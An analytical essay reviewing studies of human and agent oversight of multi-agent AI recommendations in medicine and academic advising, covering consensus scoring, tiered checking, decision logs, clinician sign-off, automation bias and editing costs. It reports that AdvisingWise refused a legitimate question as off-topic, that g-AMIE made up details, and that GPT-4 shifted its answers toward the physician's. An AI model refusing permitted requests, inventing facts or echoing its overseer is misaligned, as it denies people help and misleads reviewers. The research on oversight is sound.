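One response is to measure consensus rather than describe it. Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System*, had seven agents, among them an oncologist, a nurse and a patient advocate, rate seven options for treating cancer. The system then calculates Kendall's W, a standard measure of how similarly a group ranks a list:

W = 12 Σ(Rₖ − R̄)² / (N²(K³ − K))

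N is the number of agents and K the number of treatments. Rₖ is the sum of the ranks that the agents give treatment k, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). If W is 0.7 or lower, the system prompts the agents that differ most from the group to reconsider, for up to three rounds.

W can be high even when one agent seriously objects. Suppose six agents rank the seven treatments identically, and the seventh agent puts their first choice last but otherwise keeps their order. W is then 0.82, so the system declares consensus and stops, although one agent considers the chosen treatment the worst. Han and colleagues report an average W of the same value.

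A worse problem is that their formula for weighting opinions gives an agent less weight the more clinical concerns it documents. The formula divides the agent's scores by 1 + ln(1 + c), where c is the number of concerns. An agent with one concern loses 41 per cent of its weight, and one with three loses 58 per cent. The aim is to reduce the influence of uncertain opinions, but a concern about bleeding may be what a doctor most needs to know. The discount doesn't show in the consensus score, because dividing all of an agent's scores by the same number leaves its ranking unchanged.

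The system averaged 87.5 per cent on five medical benchmarks, against 83.8 per cent for the best rival, and experts rated the clinical appropriateness of its output at 8.9 out of 10. Neither result shows whether the consensus score helps a reviewer decide. All seven agents run on versions of the same base model, so the table above applies to them. It is safer to use a low consensus score to prompt closer review than to use a high one to justify less scrutiny.

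### Agents that check other agents

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) adds layers of checking by arranging agents in up to three tiers, modelled on nurses, doctors and specialists. Each agent gives a risk level, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a yes or no on moving the case up a tier. One yes is enough to propose the move, but the next tier can refuse it. The paper calls this escalation, but the case goes to another agent, and only some cases reach a person.

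In the tests, the second tier refused 15 per cent of the cases that the first tier tried to escalate, and the third tier refused 30 per cent of those from the second. Some of these refusals were probably sensible, but the decision record should include them all so that a reviewer can see where one agent dismissed another's warning.

The tiered system beat the single-agent and multi-agent methods that the researchers compared it with on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. Removing the first-tier agents reduced performance most, and putting the strongest models in that tier worked nearly as well as using them everywhere. This fits the evidence on inherited error, since a good first reading gives later agents fewer mistakes to repeat. On a triage benchmark, simple majority voting stopped improving at about 63 per cent after three or four agents, while the tiered system reached 69 per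 cent with six before declining slightly, so the tiered structure seems to provide a benefit beyond that of extra votes.

Kim and colleagues also had six doctors work through 20 triage scenarios. The doctors chose an answer on their own before seeing a flowchart of the agents' assessments and the final recommendation. With the doctors' feedback, the system's correct answers rose from 8 to 12, and no correct answer became wrong. The doctors alone averaged 52 per cent. The sample is small, and if feedback were as likely to harm an answer as to help it, all four changes would still go the same way one time in eight.

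In their ratings, the doctors agreed moderately on whether a case had needed a human (an intraclass correlation of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), poorly on whether the recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10). The researchers suspect that the flowchart contributed to the disagreement, because several agents and their handovers are hard to follow. The study shows that doctors can improve the system's answers, but it had no comparison group of doctors who saw the recommendation without the flowchart, so it doesn't show that seeing the agents' steps improves doctors' judgement.

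### Recording the evidence and the odds at each step

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that gives probabilities instead of prose. Decision2Care is a single agent, but its log is a useful model for multi-agent systems. At each step, the agent assigns a probability to every option on a fixed menu, such as a list of diagnoses or a yes or no to a blood test. A simple program then takes the most probable action, and orders a test if the probability of "yes" reaches 0.5. The log records the question, the information available at that moment, all the probabilities and the rule the program applied.

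For example, one patient had abdominal pain shortly after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the agent assigned a probability of 0.89 to gallbladder inflammation, even though the gallbladder was gone, and only 0.05 to a blood clot in the lung. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see the early mistake, the result that corrected it and how close the alternatives were in probability.

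On 546 past emergency admissions, the agent named the right diagnosis 86.5 per cent of the time. It was highly confident in 269 cases and wrong in four of them. The researchers traced each of the four errors to an imaging report in the patient's record, after which the agent's confidence had jumped. In one case, the report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent treated this as the diagnosis. When the researchers deleted the report and asked again, the agent gave the right diagnosis in three of the four cases. These are also inherited errors, but they began with a radiologist's wording.

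Clinicians tested only part of this. Three intensive care clinicians reviewed the agent's predictions of death in 72 cases, and in 91 per cent of the reviews they found no essential record that it had failed to read. They rated its prediction as at least defensible in 84 per cent, although the researchers had picked the cases so that the 90-day prediction was wrong in 33 of them (46 per cent). Carelessness alone doesn't explain those ratings, because most of the clinicians had also been wrong in 20 of the 33 cases. Still, the log can easily look reasonable when the prediction is wrong. Bao and colleagues leave it to future studies to examine how clinicians use the log and whether it changes their decisions.

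The method is also limited to decisions whose options can be listed in advance, such as drug doses and most choices of major. It does not work for a written plan to get a struggling student through the year.

### What to put in the decision record

Clinicians took part in some tests of Tiered Agentic Oversight and Decision2Care, and experts rated the consensus system's output. None of these tests measured whether seeing the agents' work helps a reviewer catch more errors. Decisions about what a good decision record should contain therefore have to be based on the known failures rather than on trials of competing designs. Gu and colleagues ask for the votes, the reasons for any dissent, changes between rounds, unresolved contradictions and a trail of evidence that the reviewer can inspect.

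*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a system that keeps some of this. Its agents review a draft medical opinion for up to five rounds, and the output includes any remaining disagreements, whether the agents reached consensus, and why the process stopped. If agents still disagree in the fifth round, the moderating agent may revise the draft again, and the system keeps that revision without another vote. A record should therefore show whether the agents approved the final wording or an earlier version.

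Suppose the woman's practice adds a pharmacist agent to its warfarin system, which disagrees with the other agents. A usable record could look like this.

| Entry | The warfarin case |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and deadline | Cut warfarin from 5 mg to 4 mg a day and test INR on day four. Needs sign-off before tonight's tablet. |
| Facts used, with source and date | New antibiotic (walk-in clinic, yesterday). Warfarin 5 mg a day (current prescription). Artificial heart valve (diagnosis list). INR 2.8 (laboratory, 19 days ago). |
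| Facts missing | No INR since the infection began. Nothing about eating or bleeding. |
| Rule applied | Practice warfarin protocol, current version: change the antibiotic, or cut warfarin by 10 to 20 per cent and test between day three and day five. |
| Options considered | 4 mg; 4.5 mg; a different antibiotic with warfarin unchanged. |
| Each agent's position | Planning agent: 4 mg. Checking agent: 4 mg, within protocol. Pharmacist agent: different antibiotic. |
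| Dissent, as first written | The only INR predates the infection, so the right size of cut is a guess. A different antibiotic avoids the guess. |
| Reply to the dissent | The checking agent repeated that 4 mg is within protocol. No agent answered the point about the old INR. |
| How the discussion ended | Two rounds, no changes of position, a vote of two to one. All three agents run on the same model. The writing agent drafted the note after the vote. |
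| Versions | Model, prompts and protocol in force at the time, including the instructions to the agent that decides. |
| Reviewer's action | Not yet signed. Will hold the doctor's name, the time, what she opened, her decision and her reason. |

The record shows the doctor that the majority never dealt with the objection, and that their two votes come from one model. A summary could have reduced the whole record to "4 mg a day, in line with protocol". The entry on missing facts may be the most useful, because it gives the doctor a reason to phone and ask whether the woman has been eating, which no agent could know.

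That entry needs a checklist, because agents working from a record can't be relied on to notice what is missing from it. A clinician would have to decide in advance that a warfarin recommendation needs a recent INR and information about diet. An advising office could likewise require an entry on why a student's grades fell when the recommendation is a change of major. The nursing student's entry would read "not known", and his advisor might then ask him about it before sending anything. But a checklist covers only the gaps that someone has thought of.

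### Two objections to showing the trace

Busy reviewers will object that they don't have time to read all this. Decision2Care, a single agent, answers an average of 233 questions per case, and a debate among five agents would fill many pages. A doctor with two minutes may do worse with a long log than with a short note, because the log makes her feel she has checked the recommendation.

The system should store everything but show very little of it at first. The opening screen could hold the recommendation, the age of the facts it depends on, the missing facts and any open dissent. The rest should be available to a doctor who wants more detail, or to whoever hears a later appeal. Fixed rules should choose what goes on that screen, not a writing agent, because dissent tends to get lost in summaries. The screen must also show no warnings when there is nothing to flag. Gu and colleagues found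 unresolved conflicts in 9 per cent of benchmark cases, which would mean about 18 warnings among 200 drafts a day. A doctor can take 18 warnings seriously, but probably not 200. The clinician cockpit in the multi-agent version of AMIE is one attempt at a workable screen.

The other, more fundamental objection is that an agent's stated reasoning is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the answer. Bao and colleagues warn, citing earlier research, that a language model's explanation can leave out the findings that led to its decision. The pharmacist agent's point about the old INR is a good one, but the doctor can't tell from the text whether the INR affected the agent's vote. Probabilities don't fully solve this, because they show which option scored highest but not why.

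A better test is to change the evidence and run the case again. In 37 pancreatitis cases, Decision2Care's accuracy fell by 54 percentage points when the researchers removed two enzyme results and did not change when they removed any other source, so the diagnosis did depend on those results. The practice could test the warfarin recommendation the same way by deleting the new antibiotic from the woman's record. If the agents still propose 4 mg, the interaction was not the reason, even if it is the reason given in the note.

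Reruns are easier with a system like Decision2Care, which takes about two seconds per case and gives stable answers. The language-model agents that the researchers compared it with took more than 90 seconds, and a group of agents may give a different answer even when nothing in the case has changed. The simulated spine department without a persona gave the same ruling in all three runs for only half of its cases, so a different answer after one deletion could be chance. Each version therefore needs several runs, which is practical for people who test the system before use or investigate a complaint, but not for a doctor with a patient waiting.

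At sign-off, the reviewer can check the facts in the record against the chart, the laboratory system or the patient, but she has no quick way to verify the agents' reasons. If she has one minute, she should use it to check the date of the blood test and make a phone call, and treat the reasons as a list of things to ask about.

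## Clinician sign-off and the errors it misses

Most of what researchers know about sign-off in medicine comes from simulations in which doctors review AI drafts about invented patients. The fullest test of a multi-agent system is the g-AMIE study by Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google. Guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, is a version of the conversational system AMIE that interviews patients but may not advise them. A doctor then reviews its conclusions and decides what to tell the patient.

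### From the patient's chat to the doctor's decision

The patient types to a dialogue agent, which works in three phases. It first takes a broad history, covering the complaint, other symptoms, medicines, past illnesses and family history. Before each question, the agent updates a summary of the patient and uses it to choose what to ask next. When it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, or reaches a turn limit, it asks narrower questions that could distinguish between possible diagnoses. Finally, it shows the patient its summary, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

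A system that talks to the patient can learn things that no record contains, such as whether the woman on warfarin has been eating, but it might not ask. Each test scenario had ten "red flag" symptoms that examiners thought worth asking about, and g-AMIE covered 64 per cent of them. Doctors working under the same rules covered 40 per cent, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants covered 52 per cent. Even a good clinician wouldn't be expected to ask about all ten, so these figures are better for comparing the groups than for judging whether any was safe.

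A separate guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. It looks for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, test, referral or change of habits tailored to the patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts per turn. When a patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. Raters found no advice in 90 per cent of its conversations, compared with 72 per cent of those held by doctors under the same restriction. The boundary of what counts as medical advice is unclear, though, and three people who labelled the turns of 100 earlier AMIE chats for it agreed only 80 per cent of the time.

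After the chat, a note-writing agent turns the transcript into a SOAP note, a standard clinical format with four parts: subjective, objective, assessment and plan. It summarises what the patient reported and any measurements, then infers the likely diagnoses and a plan, and finally drafts a message to the patient. In one test, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen early on and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

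The doctor sees the results in the clinician cockpit, a screen the researchers designed after interviewing ten outpatient physicians. The main complaint is at the top, the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. She can edit everything the agents wrote except the transcript. She then either approves the message, with or without changes, or sends a standard one asking the patient to come for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the doctor has chosen.

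The cockpit's most useful feature is the transcript beside the note, which lets a doctor check the note against the patient's own words, for example to see whether the patient mentioned abdominal pain. But the main panels don't show what the guardrail agent removed or how the list of diagnoses changed during the chat, so the doctor can't easily see where the agents' reasoning went wrong.

### What the reviewing doctors changed

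Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement on 60 scenarios. Patient actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases in the cockpit, without knowing whether a person or a machine had prepared them. Other physicians rated the results.

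The reviewing doctors accepted g-AMIE's message, edited or not, in 56 of the 60 scenarios (93.3 per cent). They accepted the same share of messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80 per cent from the early-career doctors. The independent raters scored g-AMIE's cases highest overall, but they judged the reviewing doctor's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. In 43.3 per cent they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7 per cent they thought the case contained too little information. They judged even fewer decisions appropriate for the human-prepared cases, at 40 and 28 per cent for the two groups.

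The doctors saw a clinically significant reason to change g-AMIE's message in 45 per cent of scenarios, and a reason to change the plan in half of them. But their edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios (6.7 per cent) and made them worse in 13 (21.7 per cent). For the human-prepared cases, edits improved the diagnoses in 17 to 20 per cent of scenarios.

This doesn't necessarily mean the doctors reviewed poorly. According to an automated rating, g-AMIE's top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 82 per cent of scenarios, against 53 and 63 per cent for the human groups. A good list has more room to get worse than better, so some decline after editing would be expected by chance. The doctors also made many edits for brevity, such as deleting the explanation of why one diagnosis was likelier than another, and raters may have marked the shorter notes down as less complete. But the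 doctors improved the follow-up advice, often added missing tests or a warning to seek more urgent care, and consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up.

The study's main efficiency claim is that review took about 40 per cent less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text. The evidence for this is limited because the figure for full consultations comes from an earlier AMIE study, not from a comparison group in this one. Doctors also seldom conduct full consultations by text, so the saving over an ordinary appointment is unknown. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing those prepared by people, probably because its notes were longer. In interviews, reviewing doctors said the work took considerable effort, and some wanted an easier way to contact the patient directly. They could use the cockpit to send advice or request a follow-up, but not to ask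 a quick question.

The doctors had no training in this kind of review, and the patients were actors with scripted illnesses, so nobody's health was at stake. The study also barely tests automation bias, because the reviewing doctors didn't know which drafts came from an AI. A doctor who knows that an AI wrote the draft may trust it more, or less, than these doctors did.

### Watching while the patient types

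*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE with real patients in a Boston primary care clinic and used a much more labor-intensive form of oversight. In the study, 100 patients typed to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version was a single agent that moved through several phases, and it presented possible diagnoses to patients during the chat, before any doctor had approved them. A physician therefore watched every conversation live through a video call with a shared screen.

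The seven supervising physicians had instructions to stop a chat if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They stopped none of the 100 chats. The true rate of such problems could still be about 3 per cent, because at that rate 100 chats would include none about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have kept them from testing the system's limits. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

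On three occasions a supervisor spoke to the patient. One ruled out a possible emergency by asking about symptoms, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. A doctor reading the transcript the next day could have corrected that error just as well. The question about a possible emergency couldn't have waited, so a system that leaves review until later must be able to recognise an urgent case by itself. The clinic study couldn't test this, because no patient in it needed emergency care.

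Vedadi and colleagues also describe a compromise that the French company Alan uses for its chat agent, Mo. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation.

| When the doctor looks | Example | What the patient may hear first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the chat | AMIE in the Boston clinic | Possible diagnoses | A physician for every conversation |
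| Within minutes | Mo | The AI's replies | A general practitioner on call |
| After the chat | g-AMIE | Questions and a summary, but no advice | A prompt review and a patient who can wait |

Live supervision protects the patient best, but it saves physicians no time during the chat and adds some work before it. Supervisors had to help some patients with logins, microphones and screen sharing. Of these arrangements, only review after the chat frees the doctor from the conversation, and it works only if the review actually happens.

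The Boston clinic had trouble with that part too. Doctors were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before seeing each patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they reported having had no chance to read either. Staff had to move the files to secure storage and email them because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system. The delay did little harm, since each patient was about to see a doctor anyway. In a system like g-AMIE, the same delay would leave a patient waiting for a diagnosis, and a clinic under pressure might be tempted to let the message go out by default.

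The clinic results are also a reason to be careful with the simulated ones. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis matched the final diagnosis for 56 per cent of the real patients, although its list of up to seven included it for 90 per cent. The clinic and simulation studies used versions of AMIE that ran on different models, and the researchers scored them differently, so these figures don't measure how much harder real patients are. They still suggest that a reviewer in a working clinic would find more to correct than the doctors in the simulation did.

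### Errors planted in the drafts

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians catch errors in AI drafts, which the two AMIE studies could not do because they contained no deliberate mistakes. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulated inbox, and four of the drafts contained serious errors. The drafts were ordinary language-model output, not the product of a multi-agent system. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelt the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, for a stomach bug.

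PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, a physician missed the errors in two thirds of the four flawed AI drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Only five noticed the problem involving a child, and between 35 and 45 per cent sent the drafts with errors unchanged.

At least 65 per cent of the physicians missed an error, but at most 45 per cent sent the draft untouched, so at least one in five edited the message and left the error in it. A log of edits would not reveal this, and a clinic that treats every edited draft as carefully checked will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. The g-AMIE doctors' habit of shortening notes raises a similar concern, since a doctor can improve the wording of a message without checking whether it is true.

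Ninety per cent of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy, and 75 per cent considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts made the physicians less watchful. If so, physicians could miss a larger share of errors in a real inbox. Four of the study's 18 drafts were wrong (22 per cent), far more than a clinic would tolerate for long, and a doctor who sees one serious error a month has more reason to stop checking.

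The experiment may also exaggerate the problem. The patients were fictitious, so a missed clot hurt nobody. No comparison group wrote replies from scratch, so some physicians might have missed the child's illness even without AI. Doctors in real pilots also seem less passive. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in such pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. This suggests that clinicians put effort into their replies, but as Biro's physicians showed, they can still miss errors.

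*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a single model. Half of them received its normal recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

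The group given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for the group given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy for the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5 per cent with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

The difference between the groups' averages understates the effect of the flawed advice, because half of the cases in the flawed-advice group contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the flawed-advice group scored about 62 per cent on the rest (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

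The preprint attributes the fall to automation bias, but the design doesn't fully separate that bias from the loss of good advice. The comparison group had good advice, and no group worked without AI. Some physicians given a flawed recommendation may have ignored it and done what they would have done alone, but still done worse than colleagues who had received the right answer. Measuring the harm itself would require a third group with no recommendations. Because every physician had taken the course, the result doesn't show whether the training helped, but even after 20 hours of it they fell well short of catching every error.

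### Making the reviewer think again

One way to help doctors catch errors is to tell them which recommendations to be suspicious of. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this idea with 72 AI-trained physicians. They worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set realistic expectations, and a warning signal for each case. The signal was a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

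The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or large enough to matter in any clinic. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the coloured light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The result also averages over good and bad recommendations. A hospital would want to know separately how often the light led doctors to reject a wrong recommendation and how often it made them doubt a right one.

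Tests with planted errors may also overstate how well a signal of this kind works. When a researcher changes a sound recommendation into a wrong one, the result is a mistake that other models weren't especially likely to make, so they may spot it easily. The light could still be green for errors that models tend to share. A fairer test would use mistakes the model made on its own.

Three outside models are a better source of warnings than the drafting system's own confidence. In the Boston clinic, AMIE became more certain of its diagnoses as each chat went on, whether they were right or wrong.

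Another approach is to have the physician commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the usual order. The trial gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, the AI answered first. In the other, the physician answered using conventional resources such as reference works, then saw the AI's answer. In both groups, the system then marked where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

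| Condition | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone, conventional resources | 75% | not compared |
| AI answers first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Physician answers first | 82% | 688 seconds |

Physicians did better with the AI's answer than without it, whether they saw it before or after giving their own. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a clinician would act on. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's had no measurable benefit and may have made physicians do worse.

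This result is weak evidence against making doctors think first, because the AI in the trial was nearly always worth following. It scored about 87 per cent working alone, and the researchers planted no errors. People who lean on an adviser that good do well. Committing to an answer first is meant to help when the adviser is wrong, which this trial wasn't designed to examine. The result therefore can't be applied to a doctor who receives a flawed warfarin dose recommendation.

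The trial did find a problem that a multi-agent system could share. Although GPT-4 was instructed to analyse each case independently, its answer shifted towards whatever the physician had already written. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first and 48 per cent of the time when it went second. A doctor who reads such a list may think the system has confirmed her view when it has partly copied it. This resembles the false consensus that can arise among agents. Developers can prevent this copying by having the agents finish their recommendation before they receive the doctor's.

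Sign-off makes that arrangement simple, because the draft already exists when the doctor opens the case. The system could hide the proposed dose until the woman's doctor has entered her own decision, then show the two together. If she enters "change the antibiotic" and the agents propose 4 mg, she has to resolve the disagreement rather than just approve a dose. This would take longer, and the physicians in the trial spent more than ten minutes on each case. A practice could reasonably reserve it for drugs that need two signatures and cases where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

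AI advice also made some good answers worse. When the physician went first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases after the AI's input and fell in 8 per cent. The physicians had no way of knowing which cases the AI had made worse.

### What editing costs

Clinics usually buy drafting tools to save time, and doctors are unlikely to keep using a tool that adds work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system. The researchers built a tool that compares AI-drafted replies with what clinicians wrote, and used it to estimate how much editing a draft would need. The drafts often ran too long, contained irrelevant or wrong medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions.

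In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. Someone checking the draft line by line would have seen nothing wrong, because the fault was a missing question. To catch such an error, a reviewer has to think about the patient as well as the text.

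The Dartmouth team adapted the models to the way individual physicians communicate. This reduced the estimated editing by 26 per cent, and the team reported a 33 per cent improvement in accuracy. They have not yet measured how long doctors spend on the edits. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages, but that a draft needing 75 per cent changes may take longer than starting afresh. He guesses that the benefit would become substantial only if doctors had to edit less than 30 per cent of the content.

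Measured time savings elsewhere are small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians in a New York University study replied about 7 per cent faster with a draft, saving about 20 seconds on a reply that would otherwise take nearly five minutes. The researchers thought that reviewing and editing drafts might cancel part of that saving. The scoping review found that objective savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

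Eighty per cent of the physicians in Biro's study agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, but saving time this way may make errors harder to catch. A doctor writing a reply about a vomiting child has to decide what is wrong with the child, whereas a doctor approving a draft only has to find it plausible, and a message about a stomach bug is plausible. The tool therefore removes some of the effort that would have exposed the error.

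But slower review isn't always better. Doctors spent longer on g-AMIE's notes than on those written by humans, and their edits still made the diagnoses worse more often than better. Much of that time went on trimming text. If a tool produced shorter notes in a doctor's usual style, she could spend that time reading the transcript, which would help her catch errors. But she might also miss more of them, because a message that sounds exactly like her own may seem like something she has already thought through. The Dartmouth team plans to study how its adapted drafts affect workload, and should plant a few errors in them to test this.

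### When review makes a draft worse

The catch rate alone doesn't reveal whether sign-off improves the outcome, because a reviewer can also spoil a correct draft. Suppose that a share p of drafts is wrong before review. Reviewers correct a share c of those, and introduce an error into a share f of the others. The share that is wrong after review is then

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Review does more good than harm only if pc > (1 − p)f. In the table below, the catch rate of one third is close to that of Biro's physicians, and the other figures are invented.

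| Wrong before review (p) | Catch rate (c) | Good drafts spoiled (f) | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/3 | 0% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 2/3 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 1/3 | 1% | 7.6% |
| 3% | 1/3 | 1% | 3.0% |

A clinic should compare the last column with the error rate of its doctors when they write without AI. If that rate is 5 per cent and the tool's drafts are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the tool makes patients worse off unless reviewers catch at least half of the errors. They need to catch more than half if they also introduce errors into good drafts. The physicians in Biro's study would not have caught enough. The bottom row shows what may happen as the tools improve. Reviewers have fewer errors to catch, so even a few harmful edits cancel out the benefit of their corrections.

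The formula's main weakness is that it counts every error equally. Catching one case of ketoacidosis outweighs removing a useful test from a great many notes. The g-AMIE figures also can't be used directly as f, because a lower rating for a list of diagnoses doesn't mean that the message became wrong. Still, institutions that measure only the errors clinicians catch will miss the errors clinicians introduce.

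The physicians in the answer-order trial did no better with AI than the AI did alone, and g-AMIE's diagnoses tended to get worse after a doctor edited them. Both results come from settings in which nearly everything relevant was in the text, since a written case contains the facts needed to solve it and a patient actor has a script. They therefore give only limited support to those who conclude that a good enough system should not need a doctor's signature.

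The doctors in the Boston clinic had more information. They could examine the patient and read the full record and, when it reached them, AMIE's transcript. Raters who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference between the doctors and AMIE in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. That advantage may come from knowing the patient and the clinic as much as from better reasoning.

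If so, a doctor who signs off after only rereading what the agents wrote leaves out most of what she could contribute. The g-AMIE doctors who asked for a quicker way to reach the patient identified a real gap in the cockpit. A button that sends the patient one question and holds the draft until the answer arrives would take the doctor a few seconds to use. No study has yet tested whether it would help doctors catch a larger share of errors.

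## Advisor sign-off in colleges and schools

Like a doctor, an academic advisor who approves an AI draft works from a record that leaves out much of what matters. She may also have several hundred students. AdvisingWise, a multi-agent chatbot that answers students' questions, is meant to make the job manageable by having agents search for information and draft answers while an advisor approves each one.

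### From a student's question to an advisor's screen

Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025) built *AdvisingWise* for computer science graduate students at their own university. A question goes through three phases before an advisor sees a draft.

Three agents prepare the question. One picks out academic facts, such as a course the student mentions taking, and saves them in a profile. Another rewrites the question so it makes sense without the rest of the conversation, and a third filters out anything that isn't about advising.

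Two more agents then gather information for up to four rounds, with one deciding what is missing and the other fetching it. They start with the university's documents, and can then search the course database or the web, or pause to ask the student a question, such as which courses he has completed. In the last phase, a writing agent drafts an answer using only what the others collected. A quality-control agent checks the draft against the documents and flags it for revision if it fails.

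The advisor opens the draft from a chat notification. The draft contains a detailed answer, a one-line summary and a list of sources, with page numbers or links for university documents. If the answer relies on the student's profile, the list shows when the profile was last updated, so she can judge whether it is out of date. When the agents could not answer the whole question, a private note to her lists what they failed to find. She can edit the draft or approve it with one click.

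This screen makes it easy to check an answer, but an advisor could still miss what the student was really asking, because the notification shows the rewritten question. Suppose the nursing student typed "failed pharm, is it even worth staying". The rewritten question might cover only the programme's rules on failed courses. The advisor would check the rule and might never learn that he was thinking of giving up. The notification could also show his own words, which would take up one line.

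AdvisingWise's developers used a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, for the agents in the first two phases and the stronger GPT-4o for writing and checking. The reverse may work better, because in tests of Tiered Agentic Oversight the strongest models helped most in the first tier. In AdvisingWise's accuracy test, the system classified one question as off-topic and refused to answer it, although the handbook covered it.

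For that test, a language model wrote 100 questions, and the researchers drew 20 of them, favouring common topics and questions that the handbook answered. An advising expert could judge 19 of the answers and rated 16 (84 per cent) as mostly correct or better. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 60 to 97 per cent. The researchers also chose questions that needed no facts about a particular student, so the result is weak evidence about advice as personal as a change of major.

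### Eight advisors and four questions

Jiang and colleagues then showed the system to eight advisors, four administrative staff and four professors. During individual interviews of about an hour, the advisors reviewed drafts for four preset questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to delegate each one.

| Question | What the handbook offered | Advisors willing to delegate (4 or 5) |
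|---|---|---|
| Does a work placement earn credit? | A direct answer | 7 of 8 |
| What should I do after a C+ in my Networks course? | General rules to interpret | Fewer than half |
| Can I switch a course from audit to credit mid-semester? | Nothing | 5 of 8 |
| Which core requirements have I not met? | Depends on the student's record | 5 of 8 |

The advisors were more willing to hand over a question the system could not answer than the one about the C+, which could mean failing the course. Jiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the seriousness of failing a course rather than to the quality of the draft. One advisor thought the reply should be little more than a button to contact a person. Another said she would first ask whether the student was all right and whether someone had been ill. These responses support sorting recommendations by emotional weight as well as difficulty.

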